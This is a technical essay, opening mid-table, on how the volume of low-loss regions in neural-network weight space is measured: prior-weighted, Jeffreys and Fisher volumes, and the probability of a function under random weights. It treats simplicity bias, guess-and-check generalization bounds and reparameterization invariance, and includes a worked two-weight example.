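|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The fair coin has the wider neighbourhood in one set of coordinates and the narrower one in the other. In Jeffreys length they tie.

A low-loss region can behave differently, because its shape depends on the Hessian $H$ of the loss and not on $F$. If the loss may rise by $T$ above its minimum, the region's Jeffreys volume is

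$$V_n(2T)^{n/2}\sqrt{\frac{\det F}{\det H}} .$$

This is Balasubramanian's factor again, and it too is constant when $H = F$. For a network trained on squared error, scaled to match a normal distribution with variance 1, $H$ equals $F$ whenever the fit is perfect. The two matrices also converge as the number of examples grows, if the data come from the distribution that the network has learned.

For classifiers, the answer is less clear. Sun and Nielsen prove that $H$ and $F$ coincide when the network predicts every training label with certainty. But both matrices shrink to zero as the network approaches certainty, and the difference between them can shrink at the same rate. In that case, the ratio of their determinants need not approach 1, so some differences between basins may remain.

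Differences can also survive in neighbourhoods too large for the ellipsoid approximation, or between singular networks. If we measure only the directions with nonzero Fisher information, the volume of a small KL neighbourhood is $V_r(2\varepsilon)^{r/2}$, where $r$ is the rank of $F$. Networks with equal rank still tie. Networks with different ranks have volumes of different dimensions, which can't be compared directly, just as a length can't be compared with an area. We can instead compare how fast the volumes shrink as the cutoff falls. Scherlis and Belrose discuss a complexity measure of this kind, the local learning coefficient. It is the exponent $\lambda$ in $V(c) \propto c^\lambda$, where $V(c)$ is the volume of the part of the basin with loss within $c$ of the minimum. When the Hessian has full rank, $\lambda$ is $n/2$ for every network, so networks tie on this measure as well.

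### Artefacts or the architecture's preference

One conclusion is that the differences in volume are artifacts of the parameterization, so a measure that removes them corrects a mistake. On this view, weights are labels for output distributions, and a wide basin is a region where many labels refer to nearly the same distribution. Which of the two coins looks flatter depends on whether we write down a probability or its log-odds, and nobody would expect that choice to affect how well the coin predicts the next toss.

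Scherlis and Belrose think volume should measure how much parameter space the architecture gives each function. They compare KL neighbourhoods to the ellipses that cartographers draw on a flat map to show how much the projection stretches each part of the globe. In this comparison, the architecture is the projection. If it gives simple functions more parameter space, choosing without bias among low-loss weights is enough for an optimizer to end up with a simple function. Jeffreys volume exactly cancels the stretching, which also removes any preference for simple functions.

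The map comparison also suggests that the right measure depends on what we want to know. A Mercator map exaggerates Greenland's size, so it is misleading if we want Greenland's true area. But darts thrown at random land in proportion to area on the map, so we need the exaggerated area to predict how often they hit Greenland. Similarly, SGD takes its steps in the weights, so the stretching could affect where it ends up even though it has no meaning for the finished network.

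An optimizer that moved by changes in output would lose this effect. Natural gradient descent comes close. It multiplies the gradient by $F^{-1}$, which gives the step

$$\delta = -\eta\, F^{-1}\nabla L .$$

Where changing the weights barely changes the outputs, $F$ is small, so the step is longer. In the limit of small steps, training follows the same path through function space whatever coordinates are used for the weights.

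Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that undoing the architecture's uneven map from weights to functions would hurt generalization. They start from the observation that adaptive optimizers such as Adam often train faster than SGD but generalize worse. If these optimizers approximate natural gradient descent, they partly undo that unevenness and lose some of the benefit of simple functions occupying more volume in weight space. Natural gradient descent itself would then be an extreme case, reducing the loss very well but generalizing poorly. Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat regions, would train more slowly than SGD but generalize better.

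Scherlis and Belrose don't test the conjecture, and its first step is uncertain because Adam rescales each weight separately and so reproduces only part of the effect of $F^{-1}$. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiment, Adam's minimum had a larger Hessian trace than SGD's, as the conjecture predicts, but this is a single comparison, of trace rather than volume. A better test would train the same architecture with SGD and with natural gradient descent to the same training loss, then compare the trained networks' test accuracy and prior-weighted volume. If natural gradient descent reached smaller basins and generalized worse, the differences that Jeffreys volume removes would be hard to dismiss as artefacts.

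## The case for the probability of the function

The probability of a function is the chance that random weights would implement it, counting every region of weight space where they do. It doesn't depend on where a particular network sits in weight space, so it avoids a problem with each of two other measures. Prior-weighted volume depends on which copy of a network training reaches, and Jeffreys volume can erase the differences between basins altogether.

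### Adding up all the weights behind one function

For a classifier, a "function" here means the list of labels that a network gives to a stated set of inputs. With two classes and 1,500 images, it is a string of 1,500 zeros and ones. Confidence doesn't count, so two networks that give an image the same label with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99 agree on that image. If $f_\theta$ is the function that the weights $\theta$ implement and $\rho$ is the prior density, then

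$$P(f) = \int_{\{\theta \,:\, f_\theta = f\}} \rho(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Like any prior-weighted volume, $P(f)$ stays the same under reparameterization if we transform the prior too. Unlike the volume of a single basin, it also stays the same under symmetries. Rescaling made the small image classifier's basin about $10^{427}$ times less probable, but the original and rescaled networks implement the same function, so the set we integrate over contains both, and they have the same $P(f)$. This holds even if the prior favours one copy over the other.

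The integral also includes regions that a local volume misses. There are $128!$, or about $4 \times 10^{215}$, ways to order the classifier's 128 hidden units, and if no two units are alike, each order gives a different point in weight space that implements the same function. That factor cancels when we compare two such networks, but the number of regions can also differ for other reasons, and those differences don't cancel. Suppose function $f$ has a single region of probability $10^{-50}$, while $g$ has a million separate regions of probability $10^{-52}$ each. The local volume is 100 times larger for a network implementing $f$ than for one implementing $g$, although random weights are 10,000 times more likely to give $g$.

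### How strongly random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured $P(f)$ directly for a network small enough to sample. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible input combinations and so $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. If all were equally likely, a sample of ten billion random networks would almost certainly not contain the same function twice.

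In fact some functions came up very often. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}},$$

where $r$ is the rank. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Only the first eight or so are within reach of a sample of ten billion, so the rest is extrapolation.

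The common functions were also simple. The standard ideal of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an output. Nobody can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a measure of how well the function's 128 labels compress. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b},$$

where $K$ is the approximate complexity and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. The theory doesn't prove that a network is biased, only that any bias must obey the bound. The evidence for bias comes from the sampling, and other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results. Probability also fell with complexity for a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

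### When the bias is strong enough

High probability for each simple function doesn't make a random draw simple. As the forum post *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out, complex objects can be so numerous that they dominate even when each one is improbable. If there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, and each has probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is proportional to

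$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.8$, functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times more likely than functions of complexity 20.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters by changing the prior. They used the same seven-input task, but with ten-layer tanh networks. When the initial weights of these networks are large enough, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. In samples of 100 million networks, a prior with width parameter $\sigma_w = 1$ gave a nearly flat distribution over complexity. With $\sigma_w = 8$, most sampled functions were complex, even though the simplest functions still had an estimated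 $10^{25}$ times the average probability.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets, and the gap narrowed as the targets became more complex. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error also rose with $\sigma_w$ and depth.

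This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks, because the architecture stayed the same while the prior changed. But $\sigma_w$ also sets where training starts, so it could affect test error by changing SGD's path. Mingard and colleagues found that the prior, combined with the training data, predicted the main patterns in the complexity of the trained networks, which supports the explanation based on the prior.

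The bias toward simple functions helps only if the task has a simple answer. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a preference for simplicity will probably hurt on more random data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks where the bias of ReLU networks is not the best one. It also lists shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy but unreliable cue, as a known case of harm. The case for $P(f)$ therefore rests partly on the empirical fact that the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple in the same sense as the functions random networks produce.

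### Predicting test error

Zhang and colleagues compared how well $P(f)$ and flatness predict test error. They used two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST task was to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training and 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 task was to separate cars from cats, with 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. To vary the test accuracy, they added different numbers of wrongly labelled images to the training data.

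Zhang and colleagues estimated these probabilities using a Gaussian process, because even a billion random draws would probably never produce a given string of 1,500 labels. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a multivariate normal distribution, and this limit is the Gaussian process. For a fully connected ReLU network, a known formula gives the covariance between the outputs for each pair of images. For ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, they estimated the covariances from random networks. $P(f)$ is then the probability that the signs of all the outputs match the network's labels. This probability is an integral with no convenient exact solution, so they approximated it with expectation propagation.

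With ordinary SGD, $\log P(f)$ tracked test error closely on both datasets and both architectures. Flatness, measured by how far the loss could rise within a small box around the weights, correlated with test error much more loosely. Training the fully connected network with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions, could break the correlation between flatness and test error, but the correlation between $\log P(f)$ and test error barely changed. For ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened the flatness correlation less.

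They also followed one MNIST network through a long training run. It first fitted all the training labels at epoch 140 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Its loss then kept falling and it became flatter, while $\log P(f)$ stayed constant. At epoch 639 they rescaled its layers with $\alpha = 5.9$. Sharpness jumped, but $\log P(f)$ didn't change at first, because rescaling didn't change the function. But the rescaled network had steep gradients, so the next SGD steps pushed it out of the region of zero training error and $\log P(f)$ rose. Training soon brought it back to nearly the same function and the same $\log P(f)$.

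The rescaling itself doesn't change $P(f)$, by definition, so this invariance isn't evidence that $P(f)$ explains generalization. The results with different optimizers are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

Counting explains part of the correlation with test error. There are about $10^{140}$ ways to mislabel exactly 100 of 1,000 test images. The probabilities of those functions sum to at most 1, so their average is at most about $10^{-140}$. No such limit applies to the single function that labels every image correctly. A network with many scattered mistakes will therefore tend to have a low $P(f)$ under any prior that gives the correct function a reasonable probability. The prior does have to favour the correct function, because a uniform prior would give every function the same $P(f)$ and there would be no correlation. The calculation uses the test images but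 not their correct labels, so it does not measure test error directly.

### The guess-and-check bound

$P(f)$ also determines how much data guess and check needs to generalize. We could make all the random draws before seeing any data. If each draw matches the target function with probability $p$, a match usually turns up within a few multiples of $1/p$ draws. The search stops at that match or earlier, because the target fits every training example. So the search effectively chooses from a list of about $1/p$ functions, fixed in advance.

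A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $N$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any such function on the list fits the data is then at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/p$, which becomes small once $N$ exceeds $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$. Buzaglo and colleagues make this precise. They prove that the network found by guess and check has an error rate below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

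$$N > \frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of parameters appears only through its effect on $p$. In the earlier example, a network with 11,000 weights matched a five-unit teacher with probability at least $Q^{-1050}$, where $Q$ is the number of values each weight can take. With $Q = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,700 examples are enough. The standard bound for choosing among all $4^{11{,}000}$ weight settings requires about 152,500.

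The same argument supports the part of the volume hypothesis about parameter space. Buzaglo and colleagues show that, among networks that fit the data, the share that generalize badly shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. With 30,000 examples in this case, networks with an error rate of 10% or more almost certainly make up less than $10^{-111}$ of those that fit. PAC-Bayes theory gives a similar guarantee for the average network that fits.

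Berchenko (2024) argues in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* that this kind of generalization doesn't depend on the optimizer, and gives an example without a neural network. The learner draws random trees of AND and OR gates, whose inputs are $n$ yes-or-no variables or their negations, until one fits the data. If the smallest tree that computes the target has $L$ gates, the expected number of tries is at most $4(8n)^L$. Berchenko applies the result to black-and-white images of 784 pixels with a million training examples. By this bound, if a tree of up to about 58,000 gates can compute the target, the learner will very probably classify more than 60% of new images correctly, which is a weak guarantee but allows a very complicated target.

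The search would also take up to about $10^{220{,}000}$ tries. The bound covers how much data the search needs, not how long it takes, and it does not directly apply to SGD.

Pakman and colleagues also conclude from the argument that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a region generalizes well depends on data outside the training set. On their view, the bias towards simple functions is more basic, since the network and the prior determine it before anyone chooses a task. When the target is simple, that bias produces large volumes of good solutions.

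### Dependence on the prior

$P(f)$ still needs a prior, but it can be much less sensitive to the prior's width than basin volume is. In a ReLU network without biases, the width of a Gaussian prior doesn't affect $P(f)$, for the same reason that the size of the box didn't affect the labels. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several Gaussian and uniform priors gave nearly the same curve of probability against rank. This stability doesn't hold for the tanh networks.

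The shape of the prior matters more, and so does the set of parameters it is defined on. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with functions described by strings of bits. Every description ends with a marker, and the computer ignores anything after it. If we draw 100-bit strings uniformly, a function whose description takes 20 bits including the marker has probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, because the other 80 bits can be anything. A function that needs all 100 bits has probability $2^{-100}$. If we instead draw uniformly from complete descriptions, with nothing after the marker, and each function has only one description, all functions are equally likely and simple ones lose their advantage.

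Both priors are "uniform", and both sets of descriptions can express the same functions. Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy. An unneeded hidden unit is harmless if all its weights into the units that matter in the next layer are zero. If 50 units matter in the next layer, this takes 50 zeros and has probability $Q^{-50}$. If the hidden unit's output also has a trainable scale, setting that scale to zero is enough, which has probability $Q^{-1}$. Adding scales therefore makes the functions of narrow networks more probable, even though an ordinary network could absorb the scales into its weights.

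*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point more generally by describing the choice of language as part of the learner's bias. It adds that bounds based on a prior are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under that prior, so the connection to generalization depends on an assumption about the learning problem.

### Which inputs define the function

Zhang and colleagues compare networks' labels only on the training and test images. Comparing them on every possible greyscale image of MNIST's size would be too strict, because two networks that differed on only one of the $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, images would count as different functions. Someone has to choose which images to use, and the choice can change which function is more probable.

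Suppose a classifier has one parameter, a threshold $t$, and labels a number "high" if it exceeds $t$ and "low" otherwise. The prior on $t$ is uniform from 0 to 1. On the inputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, every threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the labels low, high, high, so that function has probability 0.4. Every threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 gives low, low, high, so that function has probability 0.3. Adding test inputs at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 splits the first function into four, each with probability 0.1, but does not split the second.

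| Inputs | P(f) at t = 0.45 | P(f) at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The classifier that had the larger $P(f)$ now has the smaller one, although neither classifier has changed. Adding an input can split functions but not merge them, so $P(f)$ can only fall or stay the same. With a thousand evenly spaced inputs, both classifiers would have a probability of about 0.001.

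It is reasonable for $P(f)$ to depend somewhat on the inputs. Generalization means doing well on the inputs that occur, so there is little reason to distinguish networks that differ only on images that never will. In the example, a threshold has a large $P(f)$ when it lies in a wide gap between inputs, where small changes to it affect no labels. This supports using a representative sample of inputs, but doesn't determine how large the sample should be. Values of $P(f)$ are comparable only if they are computed on the same inputs, and a ranking is more convincing if it stays the same when the sample grows.

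### Continuous outputs and estimates

Labels make it easy to decide whether two networks implement the same function. If the outputs are continuous, two random networks almost never agree exactly, so every function has probability zero. Berchenko's version of guess and check for neural networks therefore accepts any network whose outputs all lie within a tolerance $\tau$ of the correct values.

The tolerance brings back the problem of coordinates, but for the outputs instead of the weights. Suppose two networks each give one number, 1 and 10, and the prior density of outputs is the same near both. With a tolerance of 0.1 in either direction, they have equal probability. With a tolerance of 10%, the second network's allowed range is ten times as wide, so its probability is ten times as large. Changing the coordinates of the weights still makes no difference, but someone has to decide which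 output errors are equally serious. The task may settle this. If every pound of error in a prediction costs the same amount, for example, a fixed tolerance in pounds is the natural choice.

Continuous weights cause a similar problem for the guess-and-check bound even when the outputs are labels, because a random network has no chance of exactly reproducing a teacher's decision boundary. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their result to a two-layer network with continuous weights by assuming that the training data stay some distance from the teacher's boundaries. For normally distributed data, they found this distance to be close to the limit of numerical precision, so the extension did no better than the bound for discrete weights.

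Estimating $P(f)$ for a realistic network also requires approximations that are hard to check. Sampling can confirm them for common functions in small systems, but not for a particular labelling of thousands of images. The Gaussian process approximation describes infinitely wide networks, so with the same depth and prior variances, it gives a function the same probability whether the real network has 40 units per layer or 4,000. It therefore can't show how $P(f)$ changes with width. Zhang and colleagues list better approximations as an important goal, and suggest that a reliable local measure related to flatness might still be useful because calculating $P(f)$ takes a lot of computation.

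## One two-weight network under every measure

A network with only two weights is simple enough to work out every candidate volume exactly. Take one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output, with no biases and no ReLU:

$$y = abx .$$

The function depends only on the product $c = ab$, so the pairs $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ give the same function. In *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages*, da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026) use this network to show how symmetries can spoil the averaging of trained models.

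We compare the functions $c = 0.1$ and $c = 2$. Each function's region contains every pair $(a, b)$ whose product is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its value of $c$. Suppose the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1 and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The average KL divergence between two functions whose products differ by $\varepsilon$ is then $\varepsilon^2/2$ nats, so both regions are KL neighbourhoods with the same cutoff. Each ratio in this example is the size of the region around 0.1 divided by the size of the region around 2.

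### Area in a box

The pairs with a given positive product form a hyperbola with two branches. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other. On the positive branch we can write

$$a = \sqrt{c}\,e^{s}, \qquad b = \sqrt{c}\,e^{-s},$$

where $s$ measures how lopsided the pair is. The weights are equal at $s = 0$, and adding 1 to $s$ multiplies $a$ by 2.7 and divides $b$ by 2.7. The Jacobian determinant of this change of coordinates is 1 in absolute value, so

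$$da\,db = dc\,ds .$$

Under plain area, every function therefore gets the same volume per unit of $s$, and its total volume depends only on how much of its hyperbola fits inside the box.

If both weights must lie between $-R$ and $R$, then $s$ can run from $-\tfrac12\ln(R^2/c)$ to $\tfrac12\ln(R^2/c)$, a length of $\ln(R^2/c)$. Multiplying by two branches and a width of $2\varepsilon$ in $c$ gives

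$$\text{area} \approx 4\varepsilon \ln\frac{R^2}{|c|} .$$

The ratio is 3.0 at $R = 3$, 1.8 at $R = 10$ and 1.2 at $R = 1{,}000$. Both areas grow without limit as $R$ increases, but the difference between them stays at $4\varepsilon\ln 20$, or about $12\varepsilon$, so the ratio tends to 1. The ratio can be much larger in a small box, reaching 26 at $R = 1.5$, because the hyperbola for $c = 2$ barely enters the box.

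### Gaussian weights

Now draw $a$ and $b$ independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The density of a product of two independent variables, as given in *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023), is

$$p(c) = \int p_a(a)\, p_b(c/a)\, \frac{da}{|a|} .$$

Substituting $a = \pm\sqrt{|c|}\,e^{s}$ turns $da/|a|$ into $ds$ and $a^2 + b^2$ into $2|c|\cosh 2s$. With $t = 2s$, the integral becomes

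$$p(c) = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma^2}\int_0^\infty e^{-(|c|/\sigma^2)\cosh t}\,dt = \frac{K_0(|c|/\sigma^2)}{\pi\sigma^2},$$

where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function, defined by this integral. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product*, gives a more general formula that allows the two variables to be correlated.

At $\sigma = 1$ the ratio is $K_0(0.1)/K_0(2) = 2.43/0.114$, or about 21. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is $K_0(0.4)/K_0(8)$, or about 7,600.

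Most of this preference for $c = 0.1$ comes from its hyperbola passing closer to the origin. Each hyperbola is closest to the origin where the two weights are equal, and the prior density there is proportional to $e^{-c/\sigma^2}$. The ratio of this density for $c = 0.1$ to that for $c = 2$ is $e^{1.9/\sigma^2}$, which is 6.7 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 2,000 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The remaining factors, 3.2 at $\sigma = 1$ and 3.8 at $\sigma = 0.5$, arise because the density falls off sooner along the $c = 2$ hyperbola as the weights become more unequal.

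A very wide Gaussian acts like a large box. *Asymptotic approximations for the distribution of the product* (2023) gives $K_0(z) \approx -\ln z$ for small $z$, which has the same logarithmic form as the area. The ratio is 1.7 at $\sigma = 10$ and tends to 1 as $\sigma$ grows. If we also keep the constant term in $K_0$, a wide Gaussian gives the same ratio as a box with $R = 1.06\sigma$.

The preference for small products persists with more than one hidden unit, when $c$ is a sum of several products. Gaunt's formulas give a Laplace distribution for two units, and *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) describes how the outputs of wider networks become closer to Gaussian. If we scale the weights so that $c$ always has variance 1, the ratio is 21 with one hidden unit, 15 with two and 7.4 in the limit of infinitely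 many.

### Fisher volume over the weights and over the product

With unit output noise, the Fisher information matrix of $(a, b)$ is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det F = a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0 .$$

da Silva and colleagues derive this matrix for general inputs and noise. As in a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry makes it singular, so every region of weight space has Jeffreys volume zero and the ratio is undefined.

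If we use $c$ as the only parameter, the Fisher information is 1 everywhere. Each region then has Jeffreys length $2\varepsilon$, so the ratio is 1. The ratio depends on the kind of output. If $cx$ is instead the log-odds of a label and the inputs are $\pm1$, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability with log-odds $c$, and the ratio is 1.5.

Repairs to the measure over $(a, b)$ give different ratios. The pseudo-determinant keeps only the nonzero eigenvalue, $a^2 + b^2$, so the density is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. In a box, the ratio is 1.5 at $R = 3$ and 1.1 at $R = 10$. Sun and Nielsen also propose a prior that multiplies a Gaussian density by the damped Fisher density. At $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is 7.8 when the damping is very small and rises to 21, the ratio under the Gaussian alone, as the damping grows. The Fisher factor gives more weight to points far from the origin,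 which partly offsets the extra weight the Gaussian gives to small products.

Requiring the measure to respect the rescaling symmetry doesn't determine which region is larger either. Da Silva and colleagues measure small movements in this network by $b^2\,da^2 + a^2\,db^2$, which stays the same when $a$ is doubled and $b$ halved. The corresponding area element is $|ab|\,da\,db$, which gives $c = 2$ twenty times the density of $c = 0.1$. In the box with $R = 3$, the ratio falls from 3.0 to 0.15, so $c = 2$ has the larger region. But their method treats all pairs with the same product as one point, and the distance between two points is proportional to the difference in $c$. Using this distance instead of area makes the ratio 1.

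Rescaling only shifts $s$, so plain area multiplied by any function of $c$ stays the same. We could choose that function to produce any ratio.

### Function probability

Because $y$ is continuous, we have to define $P(f)$ with a tolerance. If we accept any product within $\varepsilon$ of the target $c$, $P(f)$ is the Gaussian probability of the whole accepted region, so the ratio between the two targets is also 21 at $\sigma = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $P(f)$ is about 1.5% for $c = 0.1$ and 0.07% for $c = 2$.

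If the tolerance were 1% of $c$, the accepted range would be 20 times as wide for $c = 2$ as for $c = 0.1$, and the ratio would fall to about 1.07. If only the sign of $y$ mattered, the two networks would implement the same function, and that function would have probability $1/2$.

Computing $P(f)$ requires adding up the whole hyperbola, and a common shortcut fails here. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, examine a formula that estimates the density of a function from a single weight setting:

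$$p(f_\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)}{\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The formula assumes that different weights always implement different functions. In the two-weight network, $J^\top J$ is proportional to the Fisher matrix, so the formula divides by zero everywhere, even though the true density is finite for every nonzero $c$.

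Qiu and colleagues prove that symmetries cause this problem in most neural networks, at least at some weight settings, and suggest damping $J^\top J$. Damping makes the answer finite, but here the answer would still vary along the hyperbola, giving different densities to weight pairs that implement the same function.

### A neighbourhood around one pair

Scherlis and Belrose measure a straight-line neighbourhood, which excludes the entire branch with both signs flipped because any line to it crosses an axis, where the product is zero. The two branches have equal area, so this halves the volume for both functions and doesn't affect the ratio.

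Straight lines also leave the curved strip on their own branch, and this does affect the ratio. Rescaling preserves area in this network, so we can start from the balanced pair. Moving the weights by $u$ and $v$ changes the product by

$$\sqrt{c}\,(u + v) + uv .$$

To keep this change within $\varepsilon$, the sum $u + v$ must be of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{c}$, while the difference $u - v$ can be of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The reachable area is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/2}/\sqrt{c}$. Integrating over all directions gives

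$$\text{reachable area} \approx 7.8\,\frac{\varepsilon^{3/2}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

for small $\varepsilon$. The ratio is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, in any box large enough to contain both neighbourhoods. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $R = 3$, a neighbourhood covers only about 4% of the region around 0.1 and 3% of the region around 2.

Weighting these neighbourhoods by a Gaussian makes the ratio depend on which copies we compare. For two balanced pairs at $\sigma = 1$, the ratio is $4.5 \times 6.7$, or about 30. If the network with $c = 0.1$ has weights $(3, 1/30)$ instead, the prior density around it is much lower, and the ratio falls to 0.37. Both copies of that network have the same $P(f)$.

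Another way to handle the copies is to count only balanced weights. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) calculates the volume of the balanced weight settings that implement a given linear function. The two-weight network has exactly two such settings for each positive product $c$, $(\sqrt{c}, \sqrt{c})$ and $(-\sqrt{c}, -\sqrt{c})$, so all positive products have the same count.

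### Measure, scale and region

| Measure | Scale | Region counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain area | R = 3 | Whole | 3.0 |
| Plain area | R = 10 | Whole | 1.8 |
| Plain area | R grows without limit | Whole | Tends to 1 |
| Plain area | Any large box | Reachable from one pair | 4.5 |
| Area weighted by the size of ab | R = 3 | Whole | 0.15 |
| Fisher over (a, b) | None | Whole | Undefined (0/0) |
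| Fisher over (a, b), pseudo-determinant | R = 3 | Whole | 1.5 |
| Fisher over c | None | Whole | 1 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.5 | Whole | 7,600 |
| Gaussian, same as P(f) with tolerance ε | σ = 1 | Whole | 21 |
| Gaussian | σ = 10 | Whole | 1.7 |
| Gaussian | σ = 1 | Reachable from balanced pairs | 30 |
| Gaussian | σ = 1 | Reachable from (3, 1/30) and from the balanced pair for c = 2 | 0.37 |
| P(f), tolerance 1% of c | σ = 1 | Whole | 1.07 |

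The effect of the measure is clearest inside the box with $R = 3$, where the scale and region stay the same. Plain area gives 3.0, the pseudo-determinant gives 1.5, and area weighted by the product gives 0.15.

Scale accounts for the largest differences. Narrowing the Gaussian from $\sigma = 10$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ raises the ratio from 1.7 to 7,600. A box with $R = 10$ and a Gaussian with $\sigma = 10$ give nearly the same ratio, even though the box has a sharp edge and the Gaussian fades gradually.

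The choice of region explains why the Gaussian at $\sigma = 1$ can give 21, 30 or 0.37, and why 21 drops to 1.07 when the tolerance becomes a percentage. $P(f)$ and prior-weighted volume agree exactly when they use the same prior and count the same pairs, so any disagreement in this network must come from pairs that one of them leaves out.

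## Must a useful volume survive reparameterization?

In the two-weight network, the region around $c = 0.1$ was anywhere from 0.15 to 7,600 times as large as the region around $c = 2$, depending on the measure, the scale and which pairs counted. The two functions, and therefore their accuracy on new data, stayed the same throughout. One view is that a volume that varies this much can't explain generalization, so we should only use volumes that don't change when we reparameterize the network. The opposing view is that training also depends on the parameterization, so a volume meant to predict where training ends up should depend on it too.

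### The case for requiring invariance

Once training is over, how well a network generalizes depends only on the function it computes. If we can change a quantity without changing the function, that quantity can't be what makes the function generalize. Dinh and colleagues made this argument with rescaled and reparameterized networks. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) repeats it and concludes that flatness alone is a doubtful predictor of generalization. Roy and colleagues similarly want a function to have the same Bayesian posterior density whichever weights implement it. An ordinary Gaussian prior doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives a network with balanced weights a higher density than an unbalanced copy that computes the same function.

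Dinh and colleagues also suggest that the older argument for flat minima went wrong by using a KL divergence between distributions over weights, which is the same in any coordinates, to justify flatness, which depends on the coordinates. The PAC-Bayes bound keeps the KL divergence, so its penalty for a small basin, $-\ln P(A)$, survives reparameterization.

### Any metric can be carried along

Kristiadi and colleagues agree that careless reparameterization makes flatness meaningless, but they deny that a special measure is the solution. Their argument uses a metric, a rule for measuring lengths in parameter space. The metric assigns a positive-definite matrix $G$ to each point. The squared length of a small step $\delta$ from that point is $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. Ordinary distance uses the identity matrix, $G = I$, which people usually leave out of formulas.

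In new coordinates with Jacobian matrix $J$, steps keep their lengths only if the metric becomes $\hat G = J^{-\top} G J^{-1}$. The Hessian at a minimum follows the same rule, so

$$\hat G^{-1}\hat H = \left(J G^{-1} J^\top\right)\left(J^{-\top} H J^{-1}\right) = J\left(G^{-1}H\right)J^{-1}.$$

The factors $J$ and $J^{-1}$ cancel in the determinant, the trace and the eigenvalues, so all three are the same in any coordinates. If we also measure volume with the metric's own density, $\sqrt{\det G}$, the region where the loss rises by less than $T$ has volume

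$$\frac{V_n(2T)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det(G^{-1}H)}},$$

which is invariant too. The derivation works for every metric, including $G = I$, so invariance can't be a reason to prefer the Fisher metric.

The same method makes the peak of a probability density independent of the coordinates. Suppose the prior on a positive weight $w$ is exponential with mean 5. Its density is highest at $w = 0$, but the density of $u = \ln w$ is highest where $w = 5$. Dividing each density by $\sqrt{\det G}$ puts both peaks at the same weight, which depends on the metric $G$. The peak is at $w = 0$ if the metric is uniform in $w$, and at $w = 5$ if it is uniform in $\ln w$.

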